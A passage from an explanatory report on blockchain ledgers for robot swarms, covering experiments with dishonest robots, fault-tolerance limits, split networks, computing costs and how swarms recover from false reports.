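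| Physical | Blocked other robots' way and view, and shone blue lights | As slow as the combined attack, with fewer reports |

Each attack was tested on real robots, in ten runs for each number of attackers from one to four. The swarm never accepted a false answer in these runs. One or two attackers increased the time to agreement by less than 50%, but three or four increased it sharply. In the physical attack, three or four robots could form a wall in front of the red landmark.

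Four attackers are exactly a third of the swarm, which leaves no margin for an honest robot that gets stuck or misreads a colour. In 400 longer simulations with four attackers, the swarm failed five times, and in those runs the attackers ended up with more than 60% of the tokens. In the other 395, the attackers gradually lost influence. The average time to agreement fell from 6 minutes to 3.7, and the number of reports needed fell from 22 to 13.

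Attackers could exploit the reputation system by proposing imaginary landmarks that nobody can check, or by using up all the slots for proposals. A hostile robot could also copy the reports of reputable robots to raise its own reputation. Physical attackers lost reputation more slowly than some other attackers because the contract only has access to what robots report. *Swarm Oracle* suggests letting robots vote on who is obstructing them, but the experiments did not test this.

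### Honest majorities and split networks

The ledger can tolerate only a limited number of hostile robots, and this limit is separate from the rules for accepting reports. In the system that Strobel and colleagues used, robots on a preset list sign new blocks. Each of *N* signers may sign only one in every ⌊*N*/2⌋ + 1 blocks, so a minority cannot keep extending the ledger alone. If attackers control a majority of the signers, the ledger is no longer trustworthy.

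In practice the limit may be lower. Zhao, Pacheco and colleagues note in *A Generic Framework for Byzantine-tolerant Consensus Achievement in Robot Swarms* that such a ledger tolerates just under half of its members being hostile if the robots are perfectly synchronised, but only a third if they are not. Swarm robots are often out of contact, so it is safer to assume the lower limit. The nine liars among 24 robots exceeded that limit, but they lied only about the floor and otherwise helped maintain the ledger as intended. None of the four attacks on Swarm Oracle targeted the ledger either.

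The signing rule also causes trouble when a swarm splits up. With 24 signers, each may sign only one block in 13. If the swarm divides into two groups of 12, each can add at most 12 blocks before it has to stop. When the groups meet again, they keep one version of the ledger and drop the other, so an expulsion that one group recorded could temporarily disappear. Strobel and colleagues warn that an attacker could also exploit a split to gain a majority in one part of the swarm.

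Short separations need not prevent a swarm from agreeing. In the sparsest experiment by Strobel and colleagues, with eight robots in the full arena, each robot was in contact with an average of only 0.24 others at any moment. The swarm still agreed, because the robots wandered and the groups kept mixing. For longer separations, they suggest having robots gather from time to time or using drones as messengers.

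Expelling honest robots can stop the ledger. In the experiments by Zakir and colleagues, only the 12 original robots could sign blocks. If the list of signers stays the same, at least seven of them must remain for the ledger to continue. In the takeover test with the short probation, so many were voted out that the ledger could stall. If it did, the swarm could not remove any more robots or update its estimate.

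### What a shared ledger costs

The robots that Strobel and colleagues used, which carry a small Linux computer with a 1 GHz processor, had enough processing power and storage to run the ledger. It raised average processor use from about 5% to 31%. A simulated swarm of 120 robots produced a 73.6-megabyte ledger in ten hours, so a 16-gigabyte memory card would last for weeks. Much simpler robots, such as the Kilobots in the voting experiments, could not run this software.

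Delay is a bigger obstacle, because new blocks are at least 15 seconds apart. That is acceptable for estimating the colour of a floor but much too slow for avoiding a collision. Strobel and colleagues suggest using the ledger for decisions that affect safety and leaving urgent ones to individual robots. This doesn't help when a decision is urgent and also affects safety, as in the drone crashes caused by false positions.

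The robots may also have to do more physical work. Zhao and colleagues simulated an early version of the Swarm Oracle method, in which 15 robots had to locate a food source. Up to five malicious robots had no noticeable effect on its accuracy, but they made plain averaging and W-MSR less accurate. However, those two methods needed only 10 to 15 measurements to reach agreement. The Swarm Oracle method needed many more because robots had to keep travelling to proposed locations to check them.

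Whether such a group still counts as a swarm depends on the definition. Strobel and colleagues argue that it does, since robots exchange data only within 10 centimetres and need no outside infrastructure. But unlike a robot that responds only to its neighbours, each robot here stores a history of the whole group, needs its own identity, and applies rules that depend on the total number of members or tokens.

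The system also relies on an authority at the start. In the experiments with real robots, a computer outside the swarm created the first block, which contained the smart contract and the list of signers. It then played no part until the run was over. Any error in that contract affects every robot, and Zakir and colleagues point to the 2016 attack that exploited a flaw in the code of an organisation called The DAO. They suggest delaying rule changes so that robots or a human supervisor can reject a malicious one, and giving people the right to pause the system. These safeguards would restore some of the outside control that the ledger was meant to replace.

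### Removing the attacker does not undo the harm

Expelling a compromised robot prevents it from sending new false reports, but its earlier ones may still affect the swarm. In the tracking task, robots simply delete the reports of blocked members, and new sightings of the target soon replace the false ones. Zakir and colleagues similarly exclude the reports of expelled robots when recalculating the swarm's average.

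A swarm cannot recover if it judges new information against its own corrupted estimate. Zakir and colleagues showed this with the original token economy, in a swarm of eight where half the robots reported zero and dragged the estimate towards zero. Adding honest robots did not correct it, because the contract compared each honest report of about 25% with the false estimate and rejected it as an outlier. Removing all the robots reporting zero at that point would not have helped either, because the contract would still have judged reports against the false estimate.

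The ledger could help a swarm recover because it records which robot sent each report. The swarm could in principle recalculate its estimate from the beginning, using only reports from robots it still trusts. Strobel and colleagues point out that the full record survives even if only one robot does, though they propose using it for investigations after a mission. The robots would still have to agree on whom to trust, and attackers who control the vote can prevent the correction. In the five failed Swarm Oracle simulations, the system meant to weaken the attackers gave them most of the tokens. The published algorithm also has no step for withdrawing an agreement that turns out to be false.

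Other harm occurs outside the ledger, so correcting the ledger does not repair it. False scent can remain on the ground after the swarm has expelled the robot that laid it, and foragers lured into a trap are still lost after the others stop trusting the robot that sent them there. If the swarm has already acted on a false agreement, for example by leaving a building before searching one wing, the robots also have to go back and search that wing.
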